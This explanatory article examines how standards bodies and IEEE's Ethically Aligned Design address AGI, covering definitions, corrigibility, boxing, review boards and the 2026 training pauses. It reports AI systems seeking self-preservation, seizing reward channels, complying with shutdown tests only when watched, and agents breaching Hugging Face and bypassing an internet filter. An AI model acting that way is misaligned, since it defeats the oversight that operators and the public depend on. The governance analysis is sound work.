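# How standards bodies and professional ethics initiatives propose to govern artificial general intelligence

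## What professional guidance is and how it treats general AI

Professional guidance on artificial intelligence consists of the reports, codes, recommendations and technical standards that engineers, computer scientists and other experts publish for people who build AI systems, buy them or make laws about them. Its publishers are not legislatures, and most of it is voluntary. Some of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs comparably to people across most intellectual tasks. A smaller part concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. How far the guidance can govern such systems depends on whether it covers AGI, how precise its requirements are, and what happens to developers who ignore them.

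### Who writes it

Standards bodies write technical documents through a formal consensus procedure. The two best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. They run a joint committee on AI. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), 48 national members take part in it. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also writes standards. Its members include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. In Europe, the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee in 2021, with over 300 experts from more than 20 countries.

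Professional societies are membership organisations of practitioners, such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) or BCS, the British computing society. Like other societies, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has individual members and a code of ethics, but it also runs a standards association. Expert initiatives are looser and have no members to discipline. A charity or a conference brings together specialists, who agree on a text that others then sign. The Asilomar principles of 2017 and proposals for a United Nations convention on AGI came about in this way.

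### The instruments, from loosest to most formal

A discussion report is the least binding form of guidance. An expert committee publishes it to collect comments, and nobody has to follow it, including the organisation that issues it. One example is *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 2, which IEEE published in 2017 and which includes a chapter on AGI. IEEE called the report's proposals "candidate recommendations", meaning that they were open for comment and IEEE had not adopted them as policy.

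A position statement has more authority, because a society's board or policy committee formally adopts it. It commits the society to a view but binds no one else. Societies usually address these statements to governments, which are free to disregard them.

A professional society's governing body also adopts its code of ethics, which binds the members because they accept it when they join. The heaviest penalty is normally expulsion. In most countries people can write software without belonging to a society, so an expelled engineer can keep working, and the society cannot penalize a company that was never a member.

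A standards body adopts a recommended practice after a working group has drafted it and it has passed a ballot. The document typically uses the verb "should" and binds only organisations that choose to follow it. One such project, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Levels of Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, bears directly on general AI. It is meant to set out capability levels, with benchmarks, that evaluators could use to classify AI systems. IEEE authorised the work in September 2024, and it was still in development in mid-2026.

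A technical standard goes through a similar procedure and can contain requirements, which use "shall" instead of "should". The most important standard for definitions is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). It is a vocabulary and imposes no duties on developers. Its foreword refers readers to an explanation of the voluntary nature of standards.

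The European edition of the same text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), required the national standards bodies of 34 countries to adopt the text as a national standard by December 2023 and to withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. It does not require software companies in those countries to do anything.

A certifiable standard is a technical standard whose requirements an outside auditor can check. The standards body adopts it like any other, and it binds organisations that have asked for an audit for as long as they want to keep the certificate. The main example in this field is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work.

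A harmonised standard is the most formal kind of guidance. CEN and CENELEC write it at the European Commission's request. Companies can comply with the law in other ways, but those that follow the standard gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume they meet the corresponding legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. An adopted European standard has this effect only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

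This ranks texts by procedure, which is a poor guide to how much they demand. ISO/IEC 22989 passed every ballot but requires nothing of developers, while a report that nobody voted on can call for governments to halt a whole line of research.

### What counts as AGI

*Ethically Aligned Design*, version 2, uses "AGI" for systems whose abilities are comparable to those of humans on intellectual tasks. ISO/IEC 22989 instead defines AGI, in entry 3.1.14, as a "type of AI system" that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". The entry treats "general AI", "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms.

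That definition requires acceptable performance across a broad range of tasks, without mentioning people. It leaves open who decides what is satisfactory and how many tasks make a broad range. The first of two notes points to the contrasting entry for narrow AI, which is AI "focused on defined tasks" to deal with a specific problem. According to the second, many people use "AGI" in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform "all tasks that a human can perform".

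Read with the rest of the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the stronger sense, in which a system can do everything a human can do, would require the system to control a body of some kind. The vocabulary defines a task as an action required to achieve a goal, and a note adds that such actions can be physical or cognitive, including moving through a physical space. *Ethically Aligned Design* confines its threshold to intellectual work, which places it somewhere between the ISO/IEC definition of general AI and the stronger sense.

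Suppose a company sells an assistant, built on a large language model, that drafts contracts, repairs software, translates, and explains medical results. Customers find the work good enough to pay for, but the assistant loses track of any project that lasts longer than about a week, and it does not operate machinery. Suppose also that a rule bars anyone from releasing an AGI until an independent laboratory has tested whether its operators can shut it down. The table shows whether the rule would apply to the company under each definition. The last row concerns a legal category in the EU's AI Act that the rule could have used instead of "AGI".

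| Definition | Threshold | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, main entry | Broad range of tasks, satisfactory performance | Yes |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 2 | Comparable to humans on intellectual tasks | Probably not, since lawyers and programmers routinely carry projects for months |
| ISO/IEC 22989, second note | All tasks a human can perform | No |
| EU AI Act, "general-purpose AI model" | Significant generality, wide range of distinct tasks | Yes, to the model inside the assistant |

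The same product is therefore covered or not depending on which sentence the rule's drafters had in mind. If a rule uses "AGI" without defining it, whoever has to comply gets to choose the meaning, and they have an obvious interest in choosing the second note.

The EU category of "general-purpose AI model" sounds like AGI but does not require human-level ability. Under Article 3(63) of the Act, reproduced on the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *General-purpose AI models*, such a model must display "significant generality", be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be of a kind that other companies can build into their own systems. The EU AI Act's *Recital 99* gives large generative models, the sort already used in ordinary chatbots, as a typical example. The category applies to the model and not to the finished product, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 97* distinguishes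 the two for legal certainty. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines with more detail on which models count, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reported.

The definition sets no upper limit on capability. A human-level model on the European market would fall into the same category as the model inside the invented assistant, and the Act's only higher tier is for models that carry systemic risk. According to the European Commission, providers of those models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure against intrusion. However, the definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. As the definition is worded, a laboratory that trained an AGI and kept it in-house for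 research would have no general-purpose AI model in the legal sense, which is a large gap for anyone who thinks the danger starts during development.

ISO/IEC 22989 has 35 entries on general AI vocabulary, but none for superintelligence. It defines autonomy strictly, as a system's ability to change its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. Fears about loss of control, a situation in which nobody can any longer direct, correct or stop a system, have more to do with this ability than with breadth of skill. The standard's main entry for AGI does not require autonomy, however. It covers a very broad system that does only what its operators tell it, and excludes a narrow trading program that rewrites its own goals.

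ISO/IEC is also revising the vocabulary. National members voted on a draft amendment, *Information technology* (2025), between August and November 2025, and publication is planned for March 2027. The amendment adds the term "foundation model" for a model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks, which is close to the EU's category. It also briefly describes AI alignment as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with human values and expectations. It leaves the 2022 entry for AGI unchanged. Work on a second amendment began in October 2025, according to *Information technology*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute.

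IEEE's unfinished work on capability levels suggests a way to avoid the dispute over a single threshold for AGI. If evaluators could place systems on an agreed scale, a rule could tie duties to levels without mentioning AGI. But the project ties its benchmarks to typical settings, such as AI in a personal computer, a mobile phone or a robot, and testing a system in one setting at a time does not show how general it is.

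### Two tests for reading a recommendation

Professional guidance may name general AI, as *Ethically Aligned Design* does, or cover it only through broad wording. A rule for "AI systems", for example, would normally cover AGI along with spam filters and chess programs. Such a rule has the advantage of applying today, without any argument over whether AGI has arrived, but it was probably written with ordinary products in mind, and its duties will be scaled to them.

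Broad definitions can also be unclear about the kind of system that a rule on AGI would most need to cover. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". It is unclear whether a system that had replaced those objectives with its own would still fit. An auditor would probably decide that it does, since people set the original objectives.

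To pass the test of specificity, a recommendation must state who must act, what they must do, when the duty begins, and what follows a breach. An invented example in a familiar style is "Developers of artificial general intelligence should ensure that their systems remain under meaningful human control." This passes the test of scope because it names AGI, but it does badly on specificity. "Developers" might mean the company, the engineer, or a customer who retrains the model. "Meaningful human control" could mean an emergency shutoff button or a committee that meets twice a year. The recommendation gives no date or stage of development at which the duty begins, and no penalty for a breach. A company could therefore claim to comply without changing anything, and a critic could not prove otherwise.

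A tighter version might read: "Before a company first offers an AI model to outside customers, it shall hire an independent laboratory to test whether an operator can shut the model down within one minute, and shall publish the result; the certifier shall withdraw the certificate of any company that fails to do so." This version answers all four parts. It no longer mentions AGI, because the drafter needed a trigger that an auditor could observe, and an auditor can observe a first offer to customers but not the arrival of AGI. Drafters who try to be specific tend to stop naming general AI and cover it with broad wording instead, unless someone supplies a measurable threshold for it.

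The tests of scope and specificity show only whether a recommendation covers AGI and whether anyone could tell if a developer had broken it. A recommendation can pass both tests and still be a bad rule. For example, a one-minute shutdown test is of little use against a system that has already copied itself to another computer.

A sanction is the part that professional guidance most often lacks, and when one exists it usually comes from outside the text. Voluntary guidance can gain legal force when a statute or regulator refers to it, the European Commission cites it as a harmonised standard, a contract or public tender requires it, a court treats it as evidence of the standard of care (the caution it expects of a reasonable practitioner), or states write it into a treaty. ISO/IEC notes on the cover of its draft amendment that national members may have to judge a draft with a view to its possible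 use in national regulations. However, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023*, the British edition of the vocabulary, carries a notice that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

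## The chapter on AGI in IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design

The first version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, released for public comment on 13 December 2016, has a seven-page chapter titled *Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)*. More than a hundred specialists wrote that version in committees, one for each of its eight chapters. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, two nonprofits that work on the dangers of advanced AI, chaired the AGI chapter's committee. A revised ten-page chapter appeared in version 2 in December 2017, with a disclaimer that the text did not state IEEE's position.

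The committee relied a good deal on work by its own members and their colleagues, citing Paul Christiano and Roman Yampolskiy, who were both members, and several papers from Bourgon's institute. The chapter therefore records what a fairly small group of safety researchers believed in 2016, although IEEE, which has over 400,000 members, published it under its own name.

### Why the danger grows with capability

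The committee's argument starts from the objective function, the formula designers use to specify which outcomes a system should prefer. If the formula is wrong or vague, the system will pursue something its designers did not want, and the harm depends on how much the system can do. For example, a hospital might give a system the goal of reducing the number of complaints the hospital receives. If the system can only draft letters to patients, it can only make them more polite, and the flaw in the goal never shows. A more capable system with access to the switchboard and the website might cut complaints fastest by making them hard to file.

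The committee considers a system more capable if it can optimise more complex objective functions, with greater autonomy, across a wider variety of domains. It took its examples of failure from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A system may try to take control of the channel that delivers its reward, rely on what it learned in training after conditions have changed, or do something harmful while learning by trial and error.

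The committee also repeated an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that sufficiently capable systems will acquire resources and try to preserve themselves unless their objective function discourages it, because both help with almost any goal. For example, a hospital system designed to reduce complaints cannot do so while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody told it to. The argument is based on incentives, and the committee cites no experiment in which a system behaved this way.

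The second part of the reasoning is that safety may be hard to add late. Natural selection produced the human brain by simple hill-climbing, keeping whatever worked slightly better than before. The committee thought it would be quite an engineering feat to rebuild a brain so that people could trust it with unchecked power. An AI system produced purely by brute-force search might be as hard to align with its operators' interests. At the other extreme, the committee imagined a perfectly rational system that people could understand throughout. It expected real systems to fall in between, combining human design with methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts a model in many small steps to reduce its error. Large language models get most of their abilities from gradient descent on vast amounts of data, which puts them nearer the extreme that the committee thought might be hard to align.

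The chapter uses the programming language C as an example. C's designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special null character instead of storing the text's length at the front. That saved memory and made for elegant code, but it also left programs open to buffer overflows, in which an attacker supplies more data than the program has set aside room for and overwrites the memory beyond it. Decades later, buffer overflows were still one of the most common and damaging kinds of software vulnerability.

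An obvious complaint is that a chapter on superintelligence was premature in 2016, when no system was anywhere near human-level ability. The C example is the committee's best answer. If methods are hard to change late, they should be chosen before the system becomes dangerous. But the designers of C had a safer option and rejected it, while an AI team in 2016 had no such choice, because nobody could point to a method that reliably produced systems that were easy to align. The example therefore supports early safety research better than it supports the advice to pick the right method at the outset.

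### What the committee asked of developers

The committee's general advice is for research teams to put more effort into safety as capabilities grow and to cultivate a "safety mindset". It adapted the mindset from the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who recommends examining any system for ways it could fail or be abused.

IEEE's committee listed five goals for all AI research teams. Teams should contribute to research on known safety problems. They should make systems transparent enough for operators to understand their reasoning. They should build secure environments for testing systems that might be unsafe, a practice known as "boxing". They should ensure that systems fail gracefully when faced with hostile inputs, unfamiliar situations or a sudden gain in their own capability. Finally, they should make systems corrigible, meaning that the systems help operators shut them down and modify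 them, or at least do not resist.

Under the transparency goal, teams are to understand how and why a system works well enough to ensure that it will avoid the failures described earlier, even if its capabilities jump or it moves from a small test environment into a large world. A team that took this literally could not proceed with a system whose inner workings it did not understand. But the committee only recommended that teams "seek to pursue" the five goals.

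The chapter recommends that teams make systems safe by design, meaning that external precautions turn out to be unnecessary if everything goes according to plan. The committee gave the example of a system that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators but cannot do so because its designers have restricted its actions. This system is not safe by design, even if it never does any harm. Boxes, tripwires, monitors and limits on action are still worth having, but the committee wanted them only as fail-safes.

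This is a sensible way to think about a very capable system, which may get around any safeguard. But it would be a hard rule to enforce. An auditor can check whether a monitor is running, but checking whether the system would behave just as well without it requires switching the monitor off, which is when a mistake would do the most harm.

Two of the chapter's recommendations also conflict. One is to make systems corrigible, which lets their operators modify them. The other is to minimise the extent to which good outcomes depend on the "virtuousness of the operators", because a team with a highly capable system would face great temptation. Operators with bad intentions could modify a corrigible system to remove whatever stops it from serving them. A designer could try to build a system that accepts shutdown from its operators but refuses harmful orders, which would help only until the operators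 removed the refusal. The committee did not discuss this conflict. One solution would be to require the consent of someone outside the team before any major modification, but the chapter gives no outsider such a role.

The committee wanted to preserve the academic tradition of openness in publishing safety research, with researchers sharing problems and good practice across institutions, industries and national borders. It thought the case for openness was "not quite so clear-cut" for other results, because a group that built very capable AI would hold something of great economic and possibly geopolitical importance. The company that owned the results would decide which ones counted as safety research, and it has commercial reasons to classify few of them that way.

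The committee asked institutions to "encourage" staff who think their laboratory has fallen behind the best safety practice in the world to tell the wider AI research community, without fear of retribution. This goes further than an internal complaints line because it invites employees to speak to outsiders. However, the committee did not ask institutions to release employees from confidentiality agreements, so an employee who spoke out would still risk being sued.

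The last recommendation adopts a norm from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. The Asilomar principles adopted nearly the same wording a month later. The committee encouraged developers to adopt the norm but did not discuss who would decide which ideals are widely shared, or whether a company that sells access to a superintelligence at a high price is acting for everyone's benefit.

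### Review boards and their triggers

The chapter's most developed proposal is that organisations working towards very capable and autonomous AI should set up review boards to "support and oversee" the researchers, and that researchers should press for a board if there is none. The committee pointed to the boards that already review research in medicine and social science, and noted that Google DeepMind and the company Lucid AI had established boards for AI.

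The committee reasoned that a board lets researchers work with some confidence that their project is appropriate, and protects the institution from legal liability and damage to its reputation. It also observed that cognitive biases may make researchers too optimistic about the benefits and dangers of their own work. Only the last reason bears on public safety. A board meant mainly to protect the company from lawsuits may well prefer not to record its concerns.

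Members should be impartial experts with diverse relevant knowledge and experience. They should work with the researchers continually from the start of the project and consider the widest possible range of safety and ethical issues. Ideally they would follow standards the industry had developed together, perhaps through the Partnership on AI, a consortium that several large technology companies had founded that year.

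The committee also recommended deciding in advance which events during a project will trigger a special review, but did not say who should decide. It gave three examples: the system dramatically outperforms expectations, it improves itself rapidly, or it shows a failure of corrigibility. The timing matters because of the worry about optimism. A team that has just seen an astonishing result is poorly placed to judge whether it calls for caution, and without a threshold set beforehand, there will always be a reason to continue.

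To use the trigger on performance, a team would need a written forecast. Before training, it might record that it expects the model to solve 40 percent of a set of hard problems, and that a score of 60 percent will stop work until the board has met. Without the forecast, anyone can claim afterwards to have expected the result. A team that dislikes interruptions can still avoid them by forecasting high.

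Rapid self-improvement is harder to define. The term plainly covers a system that rewrites its own code and becomes more capable overnight, but it is unclear whether it covers a model that writes most of the code for its successor while engineers supervise, which is no longer unusual. A failure of corrigibility is the clearest of the three because a tester can order a shutdown and see whether the system complies, although a system that recognises the test might comply only while someone is watching.

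The chapter does not specify who appoints the board's members, who can dismiss them, what a special review consists of, whether work must stop during one, or whether management has to follow the board's advice. These omissions make the comparison with medicine misleading. In the United States, a university that runs federally funded studies on people must by law have a review board, and the government can suspend the funding if researchers bypass it. The boards described in the chapter would have no comparable legal requirement or penalty to back them.

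The Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) took up calls for boards covering AI in general, including AGI and superintelligence. It compared the existing committees that oversee research on human subjects, research on animals, and laboratory work with hazardous organisms (biosafety committees). It modelled its proposal mainly on biosafety committees and made the level of review depend on the level of risk. This improves on the 2016 text, which distinguishes only between projects that have a board and projects that do not.

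Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* defines an ethics board as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and the boards it describes have very different powers. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions, but only about content on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft's committee on AI and ethics advises the company's leadership. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee oversees the company's human rights policy and, according to Schuett, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A board can therefore influence a particular release. Meta's example shows that a company will sometimes accept binding decisions on a narrow matter, but not that it would let a board decide whether a training run continues.

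### The recommendations under the specificity test

The table applies the specificity test to the 2016 text. It has no column for the consequences of a breach because the committee named no regulator, statute or penalty.

| Recommendation | Who must act | What they must do | When the duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety effort | AI research teams | Put "significantly more effort" into safety research, with no amount given | As capabilities grow |
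| Corrigible systems | All AI research teams | Seek to ensure that operators can shut down and modify the system | Not stated |
| Safety by design | AI research teams | Choose a method that yields an easily aligned system, and use outside restrictions as fail-safes | When work begins on a system intended to become highly capable |
| Review boards | Organisations aiming at very capable, autonomous AI | Set up a board of impartial experts | At the project's inception |
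| Special reviews | Not stated | Fix the triggers in advance; the content of the review is open | When a trigger event occurs |
| Open safety research | The AI community | Keep sharing safety problems and good practice | Not stated |
| Staff who raise concerns | Institutions | Encourage them to speak to the wider research community, without retribution | When a researcher believes the lab has fallen behind |
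| Superintelligence for everyone | Developers who aspire to build it | Adopt the norm | Not stated |

The recommendation on review boards is the strongest. It specifies an organisation, an action and a starting point, and an outsider could find out whether a company had a board. Its weakness is that it applies to projects that "aim" to create very capable and autonomous systems, and a company can always describe its aim more modestly. Several leading developers have announced that they intend to build AGI, so the recommendation would cover them, but a rival with the same technology could stay outside its scope by not announcing that aim.

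"The AI community" is the least useful entry in the second column because no one can hold a community to account, and a company that publishes nothing can say that others are free to publish.

The 2016 chapter never defines AGI and says only that people sometimes use the term for future highly capable systems. Version 2, from 2017, makes the scope clearer by setting a threshold of human-comparable ability on intellectual tasks. However, it moves the triggers, corrigibility and the protection of staff out of the candidate recommendations and into the surrounding discussion. Neither version is binding, so this removed no duty, but a person drafting a standard or a bill from version 2 would naturally start with the recommendations and could miss the chapter's most concrete ideas.

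### Public comments and the missing chapter

IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* collects the responses to version 2. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer at Thomson Reuters, applauded IEEE for taking up human rights and transparency but warned against trusting self-regulation. He said it had ended badly in banking, car manufacturing, pharmaceuticals, food and tobacco, and asked IEEE to acknowledge the problem and recommend unbiased third-party checks. His warning fits the AGI chapter because its review boards belong to the organisations whose work they review.

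A different chapter of Version 1 had come closer to what he wanted. It proposed an independent, internationally coordinated body to oversee whether products meet ethical criteria, both at deployment and as they change afterwards. The examples were cars that download new parking software and a companion robot that promises to watch the children. The AGI chapter, however, is mostly about what happens inside a laboratory before there is a product, and there the committee relied on the laboratory's own board.

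By contrast, another commenter, the human resources executive Karen Rivoire, argued about a neighbouring part of version 2 that governance is a matter of empowering every individual and that watchdogs and further surveillance are not needed. Her argument fits the recommendation on staff who raise concerns. It is less convincing for the triggers, because even an empowered engineer who is the only one to notice a failure of corrigibility still needs somebody with the authority to stop the work.

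The most searching comments came from Emil Vlad, a professional engineer who submitted 18 of them in January 2018. One, which its page number places in the AGI chapter, seems to address the advice on safety by design. Vlad called the recommendation sound in theory but said that it often fails in practice, even for the complex automated systems that already exist. He blamed managers more than engineers, because managers cut safety work to save time and money under pressure from customers and competitors. He thought the effective remedy was legal and economic, and wanted companies to bear the costs of the accidents and health risks that they currently pass on to others. If he was right, the chapter addressed the wrong people, because even a research team with an excellent safety mindset does not set its own deadline.

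Vlad also disagreed with the committee about what a good system is. He wanted engineers to build AI that is ethically neutral and highly configurable, and compared it to a knife, which people can use well or badly depending entirely on their own ethics. The committee wanted good outcomes that do not depend on the operators' ethics. The comparison is reasonable for an ordinary tool, because no single misuse can do much damage. But the comparison becomes less reasonable as tools get more powerful, and the chapter is about the most powerful tools anyone has proposed to build.

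In a comment on another chapter, he pointed out that stopping a system is not always safe. An aircraft's flight management system can cause an accident by failing to operate, so it needs a reduced mode in which it keeps working. The same would be true of a corrigible AI system that ran a power grid, and operators would need a way to take over its job as well as a way to switch it off.

IEEE posted the comments as it received them and announced that its committees were reviewing them for the next version. That version, the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, came out in 2019 without an AGI chapter, so it contained no reply from Bourgon and Mallah's committee. According to the acknowledgements, IEEE could not include the work of three committees, on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality, "for timing reasons". The chapters could appear in the report or another IEEE publication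 once they had completed their review and IEEE had accepted them.

The note establishes that the AGI chapter had not completed IEEE's review by 2019. IEEE also omitted a chapter on autonomous weapons, a controversial subject, and one on virtual and augmented reality. Because the latter was not controversial, its omission makes the official explanation more believable than the idea that IEEE dropped AGI for being too speculative or controversial.

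IEEE does not seem to have published a final version of the chapter, either in the report or separately. IEEE (2023) described *Ethically Aligned Design* as a report in three versions, which more than 700 volunteers created between 2016 and 2019. Other parts of the report contributed to IEEE's technical standards. IEEE's committee returned to the idea of review boards in a paper for businesses, which listed it among themes for future papers. The 2017 draft therefore remains the latest text of the chapter, and since IEEE never adopted it, it is not the organisation's policy on AGI.

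### Pause commitments and the training pauses of 2026

Developers have since made promises that resemble the chapter's triggers. The committee wanted certain events to lead to a review, but the 2016 text did not attach a consequence to a condition fixed in advance. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did so in its Responsible Scaling Policy when it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

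Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for the change, since a careful company that stops while a careless one continues may only give its rival the lead. But it also means the promise lapses when competition is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Vlad's comment about competitive pressure describes this difficulty accurately. Nothing in the chapter would have prevented the change, because the committee addressed each organisation separately and gave none of them a way to bind the others.

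A trigger starts a review only if somebody notices the event, and a developer may not be the first to know about an event its own systems caused. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

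OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that was preparing its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A wider pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), instead linked the wider pause to summer incidents in which agents probed United States government websites.

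On either account, the event fits none of the committee's three examples. The agent did not outperform a forecast or improve itself, and bypassing a filter is different from resisting shutdown or modification. The committee offered its list only as examples, so a board could have added to it. The committee's own reasoning supports a fourth trigger that it did not mention, which is a system testing or defeating a fail-safe. If a system is safe by design only when its fail-safes are never needed, such an event shows that the design is not working as planned. A breach of containment is also easier to observe than rapid self-improvement, because it leaves traces in a network log.

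The pauses show that a developer can stop costly work at short notice, which sceptics of voluntary restraint might have doubted. They also show that the developer itself decides when to restart. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. A board of the kind the committee described, with impartial members who had followed the project from its start, could at least have given a second opinion on those safeguards, and a board with binding powers could have withheld permission to restart.

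Anthropic's conduct in the same summer makes the value of a written pledge harder to assess. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, the company reported that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did this half a year after removing the general promise to pause. Whether a company pauses may depend less on what it has promised than on how alarmed it is. A written condition still gives outsiders something to cite when a company carries on regardless, provided that the company has not rewritten it first.

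In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). An embedded evaluator is close to the impartial, continually engaged expert the committee had in mind ten years earlier. The companies would still have to decide whether evaluators can halt a training run, who can dismiss them, and what they may tell the public.

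## Legal status, liability and public oversight in Ethically Aligned Design

The AGI chapter was about what developers should do inside their own laboratories. The project's law and policy committees wrote separate chapters on what legislatures, courts and governments should do, and IEEE included both in the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019. These two chapters concern "autonomous and intelligent systems", a term broad enough to cover anything from a program that scores prisoners for parole to an AGI.

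The policy chapter is 13 pages long, and the law chapter is 71. Most of the law chapter deals with AI that courts, lawyers and police use. Only five pages deal with the legal status of AI systems in general.

### How the legal proposals changed

The six-page law chapter in IEEE's 2016 draft offered ways to compensate people harmed by AI and invited readers to choose any or all of them. Designers could give every agent an identity tag, so that an injured person could find out who was responsible for it. Lawmakers could require capital or insurance to cover harm caused by a system. States could run a payment scheme modelled on workers' compensation, in which victims would only have to show a real loss and reasonable proof that AI caused it. They would receive less than a court might award, but sooner and with less trouble. The chapter did not discuss whether an AI system could be a legal person.

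The draft also encouraged lawmakers to consider requiring new AI products to pass official tests before sale. It warned states against automatically blaming whoever switched a system on, because it is usually more appropriate to blame the person who supervises it while it runs.

Version 2 of Ethically Aligned Design introduced the topic of legal status. It put the topic at the front of its law section, partly because of comments on the first draft (Robotics Law Journal, 2018). The 2019 edition moved it after the long discussion of AI in the courts, and the five pages on legal status include no insurance requirement, payment scheme or identity tag. The later text is more careful about what an AI system is in law, but less useful to someone harmed by one.

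### Property law and the people behind the system

The executive summary of the first edition calls it "clear" that AI systems should come under property law. The law chapter is much less definite and places property status at one extreme of a range of options. Its main argument for treating AI systems as property is that this makes responsibility for harm simpler to allocate. Since property cannot owe anyone money, the victim's claim has to be against a person or a company.

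Ethically Aligned Design objects to treating AI systems like other property because they may make legally significant decisions on their own. A delivery van, for example, cannot agree to a contract. Governments would also need rules on who owns an AI system, who possesses it and what the legal consequences are when a third party uses it. These questions are hard to answer when one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a third rents the product.

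The committee listed other analogies, including pets, livestock, wild animals, children, prisoners and the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. The choice matters because each analogy can bring different liability rules. In common-law countries, the keeper of a wild animal generally pays for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful, while parents usually pay for the harm a child does only if they were careless themselves. The committee recommended that governments review these models and did not choose one itself, although a legislator who read only the summary would think IEEE had settled the matter.

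The committee was firmer about keeping people and companies liable. In its example, a burglar breaks a window with a hammer, and the law does not hold the hammer's manufacturer responsible because the burglar's decision comes between the making of the hammer and the damage. If courts treated an AI system's decision like the burglar's, designers and users would escape liability and have less reason to make the system safe. This is the best argument in the chapter. It depends on incentives, so it holds whether or not the system is intelligent or conscious.

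Identifying the responsible person is difficult, since a component's designer may have finished work years before anyone thought of the system that later included it. The committee observed that when people ask who is accountable, the answer is too often "It's hard to say", which in practice means no one or everyone. It wanted legislatures and courts to clarify liability before systems go into use, where possible. It also wanted buyers and sellers of AI for legal work to specify in their contracts who is responsible for what.

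*Ethically Aligned Design* also recommended requiring manufacturers and operators to comply with the laws of every jurisdiction in which a system "could operate". This is reasonable for a robot that never leaves a warehouse, but it would require makers and operators of software on the internet to comply with the laws of nearly every country, including countries whose laws contradict each other.

### Decisions that must stay with people

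The first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* recommends that governments and industry identify the decisions and operations that people should never delegate to AI systems, and adopt rules that keep them under effective human control. Liability applies only after harm has occurred, and no payment can make up for some harms. When lethal force is used, for example, it matters more to have a person who made the decision and can answer for it than someone who can pay afterwards.

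The committee named no such decision, though its 2016 draft had named one. Under that draft, courts should under no circumstances have let AI systems make their decisions, given the abilities of AI at the time. By 2019 the committee had deliberately stopped taking a position on where AI belongs in a legal system. It proposed four conditions (competent operators, accountability, transparency and evidence that the system is effective) and a right of appeal to a human judge "where appropriate".

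A ban based on what systems can currently do loses its justification as they improve, so there was a case for replacing it. But the conditions that replaced it would let a court delegate almost anything to a system that performed well enough. A list of decisions that nobody may ever delegate needs reasons that hold however well a system performs. The chapter gives no such reasons, so a legislator could not use it to decide what to put on the list.

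The 2016 draft also recommended surprisingly little human oversight. It would require oversight only where a system's main purpose is to improve human performance or eliminate human error. It exempted systems meant for convenience, such as self-driving cars, on the grounds that oversight would defeat their purpose. By that reasoning, a company could sell an AGI as a convenience and leave it unsupervised.

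### Records that a court can use

Systems that learn from data may leave no log of how they learned their behavior, which makes it hard for an engineer or a judge to work out what went wrong. The 2016 draft called for audit trails recording the facts behind each decision, the people who entered those facts, and the rules the system applied at every small step. It acknowledged that AI systems could not yet show the process that led to their actions.

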